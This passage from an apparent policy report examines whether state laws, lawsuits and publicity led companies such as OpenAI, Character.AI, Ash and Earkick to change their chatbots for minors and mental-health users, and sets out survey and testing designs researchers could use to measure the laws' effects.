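The clearest sign that a statute changed a product comes from Illinois. In September 2025, after the state passed its therapy law, the Associated Press reported that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans. One of them, Ash, showed people in Illinois who downloaded it a message urging them to write to their legislators. The message said the law had banned apps like Ash but left the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control "free to cause harm". A lawsuit or bad publicity would have given the company no reason to treat Illinois differently from other states.

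Another app, Earkick, changed its website's description of its chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". That may be enough to comply with a law about what companies claim, such as Tennessee's.

State companion laws could not have forced OpenAI's main changes for teenagers, because none was in force when the company introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI less than five weeks earlier. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, switch off its memory and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress.

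On 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified to the Senate, OpenAI announced a plan to predict users' ages. It began introducing the system widely in January 2026. The software uses signs such as the hours when someone is active and how long the account has existed. If it classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter settings. Adults who are wrongly classified can prove their age.

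The lawsuit and its publicity are the most likely causes of these changes, but legislators may have contributed. California's legislature was then considering SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also wrote to OpenAI that month about the deaths. They had unusual influence because they were reviewing the company's plan to change its corporate structure.

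Character.AI's decision is harder to attribute to any one cause. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. By then several families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had begun its study, Newsom had signed SB 243, and senators had just introduced the GUARD Act. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It called its steps more conservative than its competitors' but "the right thing to do", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

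No state law required Character.AI to bar minors from open-ended chats. SB 243 would have let it keep minors as users if it gave them reminders and took other precautions. Fear of a stricter law or the cost of defending more lawsuits may have influenced the company. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that children could still reach open-ended chats after the change by entering a false birthday, and that a feature called Stories still offered minors romantic and violent scenarios.

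Giella reports that in 2026 Character.AI described new measures to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to support. California's requirement to publish a crisis protocol had taken effect in January, so it may have prompted the measures. But litigation may have too, since Kentucky sued the company that same month and the company agreed to settle with several families. Bloomberg Government reported in May that some chatbot companies were changing their policies to prepare for investigations, which suggests that companies respond to the prospect of enforcement as well as to the wording of new laws.

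The order of events can make one explanation for a chatbot's change more likely than another, but it can't show which is right when a lawsuit, a bill and a newspaper investigation all concern the same death. Looking only at the order of events also leaves out companies that did nothing.

### How researchers could measure the laws' effects

Official information on compliance will arrive slowly. California will start collecting operators' reports on crisis referrals in July 2027, and most independent audits under its law on children aren't due until 2029. Researchers could find out much sooner whether chatbots comply by testing them directly.

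Researchers could test whether the laws change what chatbots do by running the same scripted conversations on the same day from New York and from New Jersey, which has no law on companion chatbots. Some test users would say they were 15, some would express suicidal thoughts and some would ask whether the chatbot had a licence. The researchers would record whether each chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, referred the user to help and responded safely after the referral. They could also run the tests before and after a new law takes effect, as Connecticut's will on 1 January 2027.

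If a company changes its chatbot nationwide to comply with New York's law, its replies will be the same in New Jersey, and comparing the two states would miss the law's effect. Researchers could partly correct for this by checking whether features the law requires changed more than features it doesn't mention, and whether users in other countries got the same changes.

Finding out whether people are better off requires a larger study. Researchers would survey young people in states with and without a new law, before and after it takes effect, and subtract the change in states without the law from the change in states with it. In an invented example, the share who ask chatbots for mental health advice falls from 19% to 15% in states with the law and from 19% to 18% in the others. The law's estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points.

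To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the researchers would need about 5,400 people in each group in each survey, or more than 21,000 responses in total. RAND's national surveys had about 1,000 respondents each. Following the same people over time would reduce the number needed, but differences between states would increase it.

People who stop using chatbots for mental health advice after a law passes might start seeing a therapist, or they might stop telling anyone how they feel. A fall in use would therefore not show that the law had helped. The survey should also measure depression, loneliness, professional treatment and whether respondents had confided in another person. To test the Illinois law, it should also include adults and record whether therapy app users switched to ChatGPT when their app became unavailable in the state.

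Suicide deaths are too few to reveal a modest effect in one state. At the national rate, about 75 Connecticut residents aged 10 to 24 would die by suicide each year. If a law prevented five of those deaths annually, the state's totals would probably not show it for many years. Researchers could also use hospital records of emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common.
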